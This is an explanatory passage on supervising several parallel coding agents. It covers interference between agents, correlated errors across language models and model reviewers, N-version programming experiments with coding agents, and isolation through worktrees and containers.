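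Unlike a robot that has to stay in formation, the three software agents can work around the problem. They can write their code against a temporary version of the format, or the supervisor can move them to other tickets.

### Does interference explain the fan-out plateau?

Olsen and Wood describe a "fan-out plateau", the point at which extra robots stop improving the team's results. They sketched the plateau but never observed it, because they considered it too expensive to test each team size many times. Instead, they gave each person 18 robots and counted how many were active on average.

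They attribute the plateau to the user's limited attention. Once the user is fully occupied, another robot doesn't improve the results, and may worsen them if it still needs attention. The simulated robots never crashed, so collisions could not have affected the measurements.

The closest thing to interference was crowding in early tests. All the robots started in one corner of the maze, with too little unexplored space nearby to keep many of them busy. Users tended to concentrate on the robots in front and leave the rest behind. Olsen and Wood call this "task saturation", meaning there isn't enough work for all the robots a person could control. They solved it by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze.

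Robots can also get in each other's way when human attention is not the limit. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and colleagues (2007) note in *A study of mechanisms for improving robotic group performance* that adding robots to a small shared area can reduce the team's total output. The effect depends heavily on how the robots coordinate.

If a developer's output stops rising at five agents, the developer may therefore be short of attention or of separate tickets, or the agents may be damaging each other's work. Long queues suggest a lack of attention, and idle agents suggest a lack of tickets. Interference is harder to identify because it also takes up attention. With five agents and a 20% chance of a clash, the supervisor in the earlier example is busy for 50 minutes an hour and spends 20 of them on clashes. Someone who recorded only the total would conclude that five agents need a lot of supervision,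 when much of that work comes from running them together.

A gradual decline in output per agent doesn't prove interference. Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot fell smoothly as teams grew, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. They attribute this to operators adjusting how much time they give each robot and neglecting robots for longer when busy.

### What carries over to coding agents

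The number of pairs grows in the same way for robots and coding agents, but clashes between coding agents are often less urgent. Two robots that meet in a narrow corridor can't pass each other, so one has to back up before either can continue. Two coding agents in separate worktrees can edit the same file and both keep working. The supervisor can later merge their changes or keep only one agent's.

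The supervisor still has to spend the m minutes on a postponed clash, and m may grow as the agents build more code on incompatible versions.

Software clashes can also be harder to notice. An operator can see a box turn, but version control detects only textual conflicts, where it can't combine two sets of edits automatically. It misses semantic conflicts, where the edits combine cleanly but the resulting code fails. For example, one agent might change a function to return prices in cents while another writes a page that expects dollars. The changes could merge without a warning, and the page would show prices 100 times too high. The supervisor would need a test or a careful review to catch the error.

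Distance also limits interference less among coding agents than among robots. A robot can only bump into nearby robots, but a change to a shared function can affect any agent whose code calls it.

Merge conflicts in public repositories give some idea of q for coding agents, but estimating m requires data on supervisors' time. No published experiment appears to have measured how one person's capacity changes as coding agents become more dependent on each other. The closest is Long and colleagues' test of ParallelPilot, their tool for planning and monitoring parallel sessions. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on one small application with the tool and 20 minutes on another without it. Each application had six tickets. Two required changes to the same file, two formed a chain in which one depended on the other, and two were independent.

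At their busiest, the developers ran an average of 3.25 agents at once with the tool and 2.31 without it. With the tool, they also completed an average of 5.69 of the six tickets, compared with 4.19, and reported less conflict between agents. The tool warned them about shared files and dependencies, but it also kept records of each session and showed which agents needed attention, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding clashes.

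The mix of dependent and independent tickets was also the same in both conditions, so the results don't show how much the dependencies hindered the work. Nobody had to review code or merge changes, which is when many clashes would be found. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with the tool, so some might have run more agents if they had been given more work.

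## How often different language models make the same mistake

Agents working in separate modules may never touch each other's work, but they can still make the same mistakes because they often share a model or use models with similar weaknesses. Shared mistakes are hard to count in long coding tasks, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, where researchers give many models the same questions with known answers.

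### Shared wrong answers on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

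Helm's questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

On Hugging Face, two models agreed about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and about 8 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, but about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A supervisor who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

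Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. This figure is probably too high, because an odd human rating would make every model seem wrong in the same direction.

### Removing the agreement that accuracy produces

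Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Independent models agree when both are right, or when both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options,

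expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 640 questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 13, so they would agree on 653. Suppose they are actually both right on 720 and both wrong on 120, and choose the same wrong option on 72 (60%) of those 120. They then agree on 792 questions, and CAPA is (792 − 653) / (1,000 − 653) = 0.40. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independent models would have, and 1 means complete agreement. If each model were right only half the time, the same 792 agreements would give a CAPA of 0.69, because independent models would agree on only a third of the questions.

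The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model gives each option, not just its top choice. If one model gives two options 51% and 49% and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but CAPA counts them as agreeing about half the time.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, as measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models with extra training in following instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they didn't establish a cause.

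Better models with a higher CAPA share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes, so a second model catches a smaller proportion of them. They don't necessarily fail together more often, because two models that each fail on 5% of questions can't both fail on more than 5%, however similar they are.

### Some wrong answers are more tempting

CAPA and the agreement rate on errors both treat all wrong options alike. If a question has one convincing wrong option and two absurd ones, even independent models will often choose the convincing one when they answer wrongly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

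Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to correct for tempting wrong answers, using 38 models and ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. Agreement was still about 0.14 above the expected level, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for every model still raise the result. Tempting answers seem to explain some of the agreement on wrong answers, but not all of it.

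### Newer models and open-ended questions

In one test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, three 2026 models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) each picked the better response in 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers made little difference. Among the six leading models in the paper, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

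Errors in the answer key could account for some of the mistakes that models appear to share. When the key is wrong, every model that chooses the better response gets marked wrong. Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of pairs, and the key is wrong on 3%. Each judge appears to err on 7.7% of pairs, and the apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33, although the real errors are uncorrelated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation, but that test used ten weaker judges, which were already wrong on over a third of pairs. A faulty key matters more for accurate models because it accounts for a larger share of their apparent errors.

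Adding weaker models to a panel can make its members' errors more independent without making the panel more accurate. The errors of a leading model and a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) had a correlation of only 0.07. But a panel of six leading and five small models was right on 91.5% of pairs by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

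Models also share errors on questions that aren't multiple choice. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two estimates had a correlation of 0.91 if they came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. Using different models therefore helped only a little. By the effective-number formula, ten estimates from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and ten from different models are equivalent to about 1.6.

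*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Models also often give the same answer when many answers are correct. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to name one member of each of 96 categories, up to eight times each. For trees, 95% of the answers were "oak". In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. Answers from the 87 models from major labs were at least as uniform as those from the whole group. People's answers varied more than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

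Parikh didn't test programming choices, but agents may have similar defaults there. If a ticket doesn't specify a date format and two agents choose the same one, they may agree only because that format is a common default. The supervisor still has to check that it suits the project.

### Errors that one model repeats

A supervisor might instead run one model several times and distrust answers that vary. This catches only mistakes that vary between runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied "self-consistent errors", meaning wrong answers that keep the same meaning in 15 repeated samples. They tested nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more.

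Detectors that rely on disagreement work poorly on these self-consistent errors. One, semantic entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and flags a question if the answers fall into many groups. Tan and colleagues scored it by how often it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. A supervisor therefore can't assume an answer is right because three sessions of one model agree on it.

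Using a different model may still help. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. This is compatible with the 60% on Helm because the 9.6% is a share that includes questions Llama got right, while the Helm figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% comes from a single pair of models.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a better detector. A second model reads the first model's answer, and a small classifier checks the second model's internal activity for signs of error. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested. However, a supervisor of commercial agents usually can't access a model's internal activity.

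### What agreement is worth

In the CAPA example, each model is right 80% of the time. When two independent models agree, they are right 98% of the time (640 of 653). With the shared errors in the example, they are right 91% of the time (720 of 792). Agreement still makes an answer more likely to be right, but the chance that it is wrong is 9% instead of 2%.

Suppose a supervisor accepts every answer on which the two models agree and checks the rest. The first model makes 200 mistakes. If the models' errors were independent, the supervisor would accept about 13 of these mistakes, but because the models share errors, 72 get through. The supervisor still catches the other 128 by checking only 208 of the 1,000 questions. Disagreements are therefore worth checking even when agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

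Adding more models to a panel doesn't necessarily prevent shared mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. These unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

The best single model can be more accurate than a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

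All these figures come from short questions, so they don't give a failure rate for coding agents. An agent that works for an hour can run tests and correct itself, but it also makes many decisions that could go wrong. The figures also apply less to agents working on different tickets, which share errors only where those errors have a common cause.

### When a reviewer shares the author's mistakes

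A supervisor may ask one agent to review another's work. If the reviewer solves the problem itself and compares answers, it approves any mistake that both make. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each grading model overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own provider or family.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without giving the judges an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

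The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong tendency for leading models to favour answers from their own family.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy rises when only the answers that a reviewer model accepts are kept. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. However, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already check their work while solving a problem, which may also explain why a second check adds little.

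Experiments with code suggest that a reviewer's ability can matter more than its origin. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 drafted solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft and wrote a final version without running any code.

| Author | Passed without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
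|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When reviewing Codex's drafts, Claude fixed 26 of the 33 failures and Codex fixed 21. But Codex and Claude each fixed only 3 of Claude's 10 failures, and Codex broke 13 programs that had worked. Even after the best review, Codex's drafts did slightly worse than Claude's unreviewed ones. For these problems, a supervisor would have done at least as well by giving Claude the task without a review.

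Two different models may find more errors than one model reviewing twice. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Claude may also notice planted errors more easily than its own mistakes.

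## Experiments on whether mixing agents makes their failures independent

A program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so models that pick the same wrong option might still write programs with different faults. Two groups of researchers tested this in 2026, using methods adapted from a 1980s experiment with human programmers.

### Twenty-seven students and one specification

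Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same program in Pascal. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

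Even so, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have caused this about 127 times, according to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). All the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common lecturer can't explain them. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it.

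Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but their programs compared numbers to only six significant digits, so they got borderline cases wrong. More than one student also forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is zero, as well as when it is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

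### The same program from coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations of harness, model and language. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers.

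Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the other 21 gave no answers, because 12 agents didn't produce the required file and 5 programs crashed immediately. In the million tests that followed, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they failed independently.

To calculate the expected number, Ron and colleagues start with each program's own failure rate. If program i fails on a proportion pᵢ of inputs and failures are independent, then

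P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₄₈)

is the chance that no program fails on a given input. P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, which is the sum, over all the programs, of the chance that this program fails and the other 47 don't. The expected number of joint failures is therefore

1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

Suppose three programs fail on 10,000, 400 and 400 inputs out of a million. If their failures were independent, the first and second would fail together on about 4 inputs, as would the first and third. The second and third would fail together on an average of 0.16 inputs. The expected total is about 8.2 joint failures, nearly all from the two pairs that include the first program.

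The real experiment had a program like this, which failed 10,469 times. Pairs that include it account for about three quarters of the 115 expected joint failures, so the overall comparison (429 observed against 115 expected) makes the other programs look more independent than they were. The 17 Rust programs failed together on 419 inputs, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs also failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than 3 expected. Shape of Code calculated somewhat different numbers for each language, but also found far more joint failures than expected.

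Ron and colleagues then compared pairs of programs. The table leaves out any pair containing a program that never fails, because such a program can't share a failure.

| Pairs in which both programs failed at least once | Failed on exactly the same inputs |
|---|---|
| Same harness | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Different harnesses | 87 of 158 (55%) |
| Same language | 40 of 64 (63%) |
| Different languages | 81 of 146 (55%) |

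Mixing agents from different harnesses helped a little. Failures were not positively correlated in 50 of the 158 mixed pairs, compared with 6 of the 52 pairs from the same harness. But over half of the mixed pairs still failed on exactly the same inputs.

The small differences in the table are weak evidence, because each program appears in many pairs. One group of 16 programs with identical failures accounts for 120 of the 121 matching pairs, so the percentages depend on which few agents happened to make one mistake. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because Claude Code ran only Anthropic's models and Codex ran only OpenAI's. Each combination ran only once, so the results don't show how much two runs of the same agent would have differed.

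None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests failed afterwards, so a supervisor who had used only Codex would have done better than one who deliberately mixed harnesses. But the supervisor could not have known this in advance.

### One geometry mistake in many programs

Most of the joint failures came from a single mistake. Condition 9 is met if the data contain three points, a given number of positions apart, that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius. To check this, a program has to find the smallest circle that covers all three points. Many agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

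The smallest circle that covers the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. Their circumcircle has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

The two circles differ only if the three points form an obtuse triangle. Even then, the mistake changes the answer to condition 9 only if no other three points in the data actually exceed the limit, so the fault rarely shows up. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

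Ron and colleagues don't report how many programs failed on these 419 inputs, but their majority-voting results are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 of the 48 did. The students' mistakes were more varied, even though the students all wrote in Pascal, while the agents came from several companies and used three languages. When the students' programs failed together, most often only two did, and never more than 8 of the 27.

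In their introduction, Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems to excuse the agents too much for the circumcircle error. The specified test is whether the points fit in a circle, with no mention of a circle through all three, and the researchers classify the mistake as an implementation error in their fault analysis. Knight and Leveson also thought that none of the students' shared faults came from ambiguous wording.

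The specification did cause some programs that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to fail, because it allows an angle to be measured in either direction, and rounding can then change the answer. A supervisor could prevent such failures with a clearer specification. To catch the circumcircle mistake, the supervisor would have to think of including a test with an obtuse triangle.

### What a majority vote removes

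Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority output of each. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

Suppose three programs each fail on 419 of a million inputs. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on about 0.5 inputs in a million (3 × 0.000419² × 1,000,000). If two of the programs have the same fault, they give the same wrong answer and outvote the third on all 419 inputs.

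If 18 of the 48 programs have the circumcircle fault, then 5,406 of the 17,296 groups contain at least two faulty programs. Those groups alone would bring the mean to 130.96 failures per group, almost exactly the published figure. Picking three programs at random and letting them vote would therefore take three times the work of picking one, but would reduce the chance of ending up with this fault only from 37.5% to 31%.

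Most of the fall in the mean came from outvoting the one very bad program. Leaving that program out would have reduced the mean for single programs from 387 to about 173.

Ron and colleagues argue that correlated versions are still useful, taking up an argument Hatton made in 1997 about human-written programs. Voting is worthwhile as long as it does better than a single version, even if failures aren't independent. Voting cut the worst result from 10,469 failures to 419, which matters to someone who can't tell a bad program from a good one beforehand. Agents have also removed the main objection to N-version programming, the cost of paying several teams to write the same program. And when many agents fail on the same condition, the supervisor can see which part of the specification needs attention.

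This case is strongest for software that will run in three versions, such as a safety system. Most supervisors want to keep only one program, and they can get more from comparing the programs than from counting votes. With 18 faulty programs out of 48, all three members of a group would have the circumcircle fault in only 5% of groups. In another 27%, two would have it and the third would disagree. A supervisor who investigated every disagreement would miss the fault in 5% of groups, compared with 31% under majority voting.

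That would take many test inputs, since this fault makes the programs disagree on only about one random input in 2,400. The supervisor would also have to work out which program was right each time they disagreed, which would use the attention that fan-out is supposed to measure.

### Twelve models on 224 contest problems

One specification can't show whether such a concentrated mistake is typical. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust). They used three styles of prompt. One asked only for a solution, one encouraged step-by-step reasoning and one asked for an unconventional approach. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of problem, language and prompt. The models only answered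 prompts and couldn't run and correct their code as agents could.

The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They then checked whether the remaining solutions failed the same tests more often than chance would predict. Suppose two programs each fail 4 of the 10 ordinary tests for a problem. If the failures fell at random, the programs would share 4 × 4 / 10 = 1.6 failures on average. The similarity score is the difference between the observed and expected numbers of shared failures, divided by the standard deviation. Programs that fail the same four tests score 3, and independent programs score 0 on average. The remaining solutions scored 2.04 on average.

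To measure what this costs a vote, Nogueira and colleagues define redundancy effectiveness as the proportion of the possible gain from voting that a group of programs achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (success with voting − average success of one program) / (expected success with voting if failures were independent − average success of one program)

A program or group succeeds on a problem only if it passes every test. For example, if single programs succeed on 80% of problems and voting raises this to 84%, when independent failures would have raised it to 90%, the effectiveness is 0.4, because voting gained 4 of the 10 percentage points expected.

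Whether a majority vote succeeds depends on whether the faulty programs fail the same tests. For example, a group might contain one correct program and two that each fail 2 of 10 tests. If the two faulty programs have no failed test in common, the majority is right on every test and the group solves the problem. One shared failure is enough for the group to fail, even though one member solved the problem.

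In the experiment, voting raised the success rate from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. The starting figure is hard to square with the paper's other totals, which imply that about 68% of the remaining solutions passed every test, perhaps because the averages weight the problems differently. The comparison between kinds of group is more informative than the absolute level:

| What the programs in a group had in common | Effectiveness with three programs | Effectiveness with five programs |
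|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All groups, whatever they shared | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Groups with at least two models, at least two languages or at least two prompt styles all scored 0.44. Using different models therefore helps most, and all twelve models did better with other models than with copies of themselves. But the groups missed more than half of the possible gain, and using five programs instead of three didn't recover it.

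Varying the prompt did almost nothing. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this in a simpler setting, where several agents with the same base model extract a number from the same source. Let σ² be the variance of the source's own error, ν² the variance of an agent's reading error, and γ the correlation between two agents' reading errors. However many agents there are, the precision of their combined estimate can't exceed

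1 / (σ² + γν²)

If σ² and ν² are both 1 and γ is 0.5, one agent has a precision of 0.5, and infinitely many together have a precision of 0.67. A new prompt can change the part of the error that varies between agents, but the part that comes from the shared model remains. But the contest experiment tested only general prompt styles, and telling one agent to use a particular algorithm and another to avoid it might make more difference.

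Failures were also more alike on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where the average similarity score was 3.39, compared with 2.04 on ordinary tests. Part of this increase arises because there were more edge-case tests, and the score's maximum is the square root of one less than the number of tests. The maximum is 3 for ten ordinary tests and about 4.4 for the edge cases, which averaged 20.6 per problem. As a share of the maximum, similarity rose from roughly 68% to 77%. The gap between same-model and different-model pairs also widened, so a second copy of a model is particularly poor protection against unusual inputs.

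Programs that fail on different tests can still have the same fault. The researchers read about 650 faulty solutions to 15 of the problems. On one problem, about which values on a grid are connected, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of using totals, such as the size of the grid, when the answer depended on its layout. Counting shared failures therefore understates how often the models make the same reasoning mistake. Similarly, one misunderstanding caused 231 failures in one student's program and 37 in another's.

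No mixture beat the best model alone. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had a success rate of 98% by itself, while the strongest pair, which combined it with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97%. A supervisor who already knows which model is best for a task has little reason to add others.

### Why stronger models looked more different here

On the leaderboards, more accurate models were more likely to share their wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues, however, found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, and that the most similar pairs consisted of weak models, such as Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things.

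Kim and colleagues compared which wrong option two models chose. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two faulty programs for the same problem failed the same tests, even if their wrong outputs differed. If two strong models failed on the same 10 of the 224 problems, but on different tests each time, their similarity score would be low. A supervisor who gave both models one of those problems would still get two faulty programs.

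The kinds of mistake also differ between the contest problems and multiple-choice tests. In the contest problems, weak models often shared crude faults that strong models avoided. One problem could be solved in constant time, but 254 solutions used a slow loop and timed out on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models wrote none. On a multiple-choice test, accurate models also avoid the easy mistakes, but their remaining errors must fall on one of a few wrong options, some of which are more plausible than others.

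The contest experiment also tested only twelve models, and only three solved more than 70% of the problems they hadn't already failed at the filtering stage. The twelve included older models such as Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but no leading model of 2026. The leaderboard studies covered many more models, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found strongly correlated errors among three of this year's best. It would be risky to assume that today's leading models fail differently because GPT-OSS did.

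Ron and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their results are also inconclusive. The GPT models in Codex avoided the circumcircle mistake, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it in Pascal. The study used one specification and ran each combination once, so the models may really differ, or the result may be partly luck.

### Choosing which models to mix

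Some pairs of models help more than others, so a supervisor might look for the pairs that help most. In the contest experiment, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least similar failures, with a score of 0.80 on ordinary tests. Groups drawn from those two also had the highest redundancy effectiveness, 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. At the other extreme, a vote among five programs from Ministral 3 and a small Qwen coding model did worse than one program did on average.

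*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) tests a way to choose such teams. The method scores models on practice questions, then favours accurate models whose errors have a low correlation and whose answers differ. The teams of three it selected from 11 small open-weight models answered 75.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen for accuracy alone and about 71.9% for random teams. Most of the improvement over random teams came from picking accurate models, and only 0.8 percentage points came from picking ones that complement each other.

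Company names are a poor guide to which models fail independently. Tieman and Markou warn that counting providers or model families can overstate a group's diversity, and they recommend measuring how the models behave. The right combination of models may also depend on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 on one task to 0.50 on another. A supervisor would therefore need failure data from tasks like their own, and few people have such data.

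Some mixtures gain much less than the contest programs did. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) combined GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama to decide how forecasting questions had turned out. The models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. Combining the models raised accuracy by 1 percentage point over a single model, while independent errors would have raised it by about 9.

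### Mixed teams on longer tasks

Both programming experiments gave every model the same problems, so they don't show whether mixing models would prevent agents on different tasks from making the same mistake about something the tasks share, such as a library. The programs were also short, or at least self-contained, whereas agents often work for hours in a large codebase.

Other researchers have combined different models on longer tasks, but they measured performance and not whether the models failed together. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents a compiled program and its documentation and asked them to rebuild it. The lead agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and could delegate work to helpers. When the helpers used a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and only explored and planned, the team got 47.5% of the improvement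 that an all-Sol team did, for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol working alone.

Luna's lower price is a good reason to mix models, but it has little to do with making failures independent. Luna and Sol belong to the same family. The planning helpers gathered information for Sol, a stronger agent, which had a chance to catch their mistakes. Copying this arrangement could save money without protecting against mistakes that the two models share.

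In *AgentFugue* (2026), agents shared notes while they researched difficult questions. Adding an agent helped more in mixed-model teams than in single-model teams, and a smaller mixed team could match the largest single-model team. Agreement between different models was also a better sign that an answer was right than agreement between copies of one model. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding copies of one model soon stops helping, because their outputs repeat much of the same information. But in *AgentFugue* the weaker models gained most from working with stronger ones, so some of the mixed teams' advantage could come from having stronger models rather than from diversity.

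A team also has to recognise which member is right. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) had different leading models discuss problems freely, without assigned roles. The teams consistently failed to make full use of their most expert member, even when told who it was. An agent that avoids a mistake helps little if the others persuade it to change its answer, or if the supervisor sees only the team's final answer.

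Mixing models can make it harder for agents to work together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put three models in a simulated world as a warrior, a forager and a miner. The researchers compared six mixed teams with the average performance of the same models when each was teamed with copies of itself. The mixed teams mostly did better on basic tasks, but all six did worse on tasks that required coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average. If coding agents behave the same way, a supervisor who mixes models to avoid shared mistakes may have to spend more time making their work fit together.

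## Experiments on isolated agents whose changes are merged later

Agents can overwrite each other's files whether or not they run the same model. The usual way to prevent this is to give each agent its own copy of the files, or its own environment, and have the supervisor merge the results afterwards. How much interference this isolation prevents depends on what the agents still share.

### What worktrees and containers separate

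*AblateCell* (2026) notes that a worktree keeps an agent's build output and untracked files separate, as well as its source files and branch. A new worktree contains only what the repository stores, so Verdent's *how to run parallel claude code agents* recommends installing the project's packages in each one before an agent builds or tests anything.

The Prompt Shelf recommends containers or virtual machines to separate the databases and network that worktrees still share. A container has its own file system, processes and installed software, and usually its own network ports. It takes 10 to 60 seconds to set up, while a worktree takes under a second, according to Claude Code Examples' *Claude Code Git Worktrees*.

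| | Separate worktrees | Separate containers |
|---|---|---|
| Source files and branch | Separate | Separate |
| Temporary folders, caches and system-wide software | Shared | Separate, unless someone connects them |
| Network ports | Shared | Usually separate |
| A database or outside service that both agents use | Shared | Shared |
| Model and project instructions | Usually the same | Usually the same |

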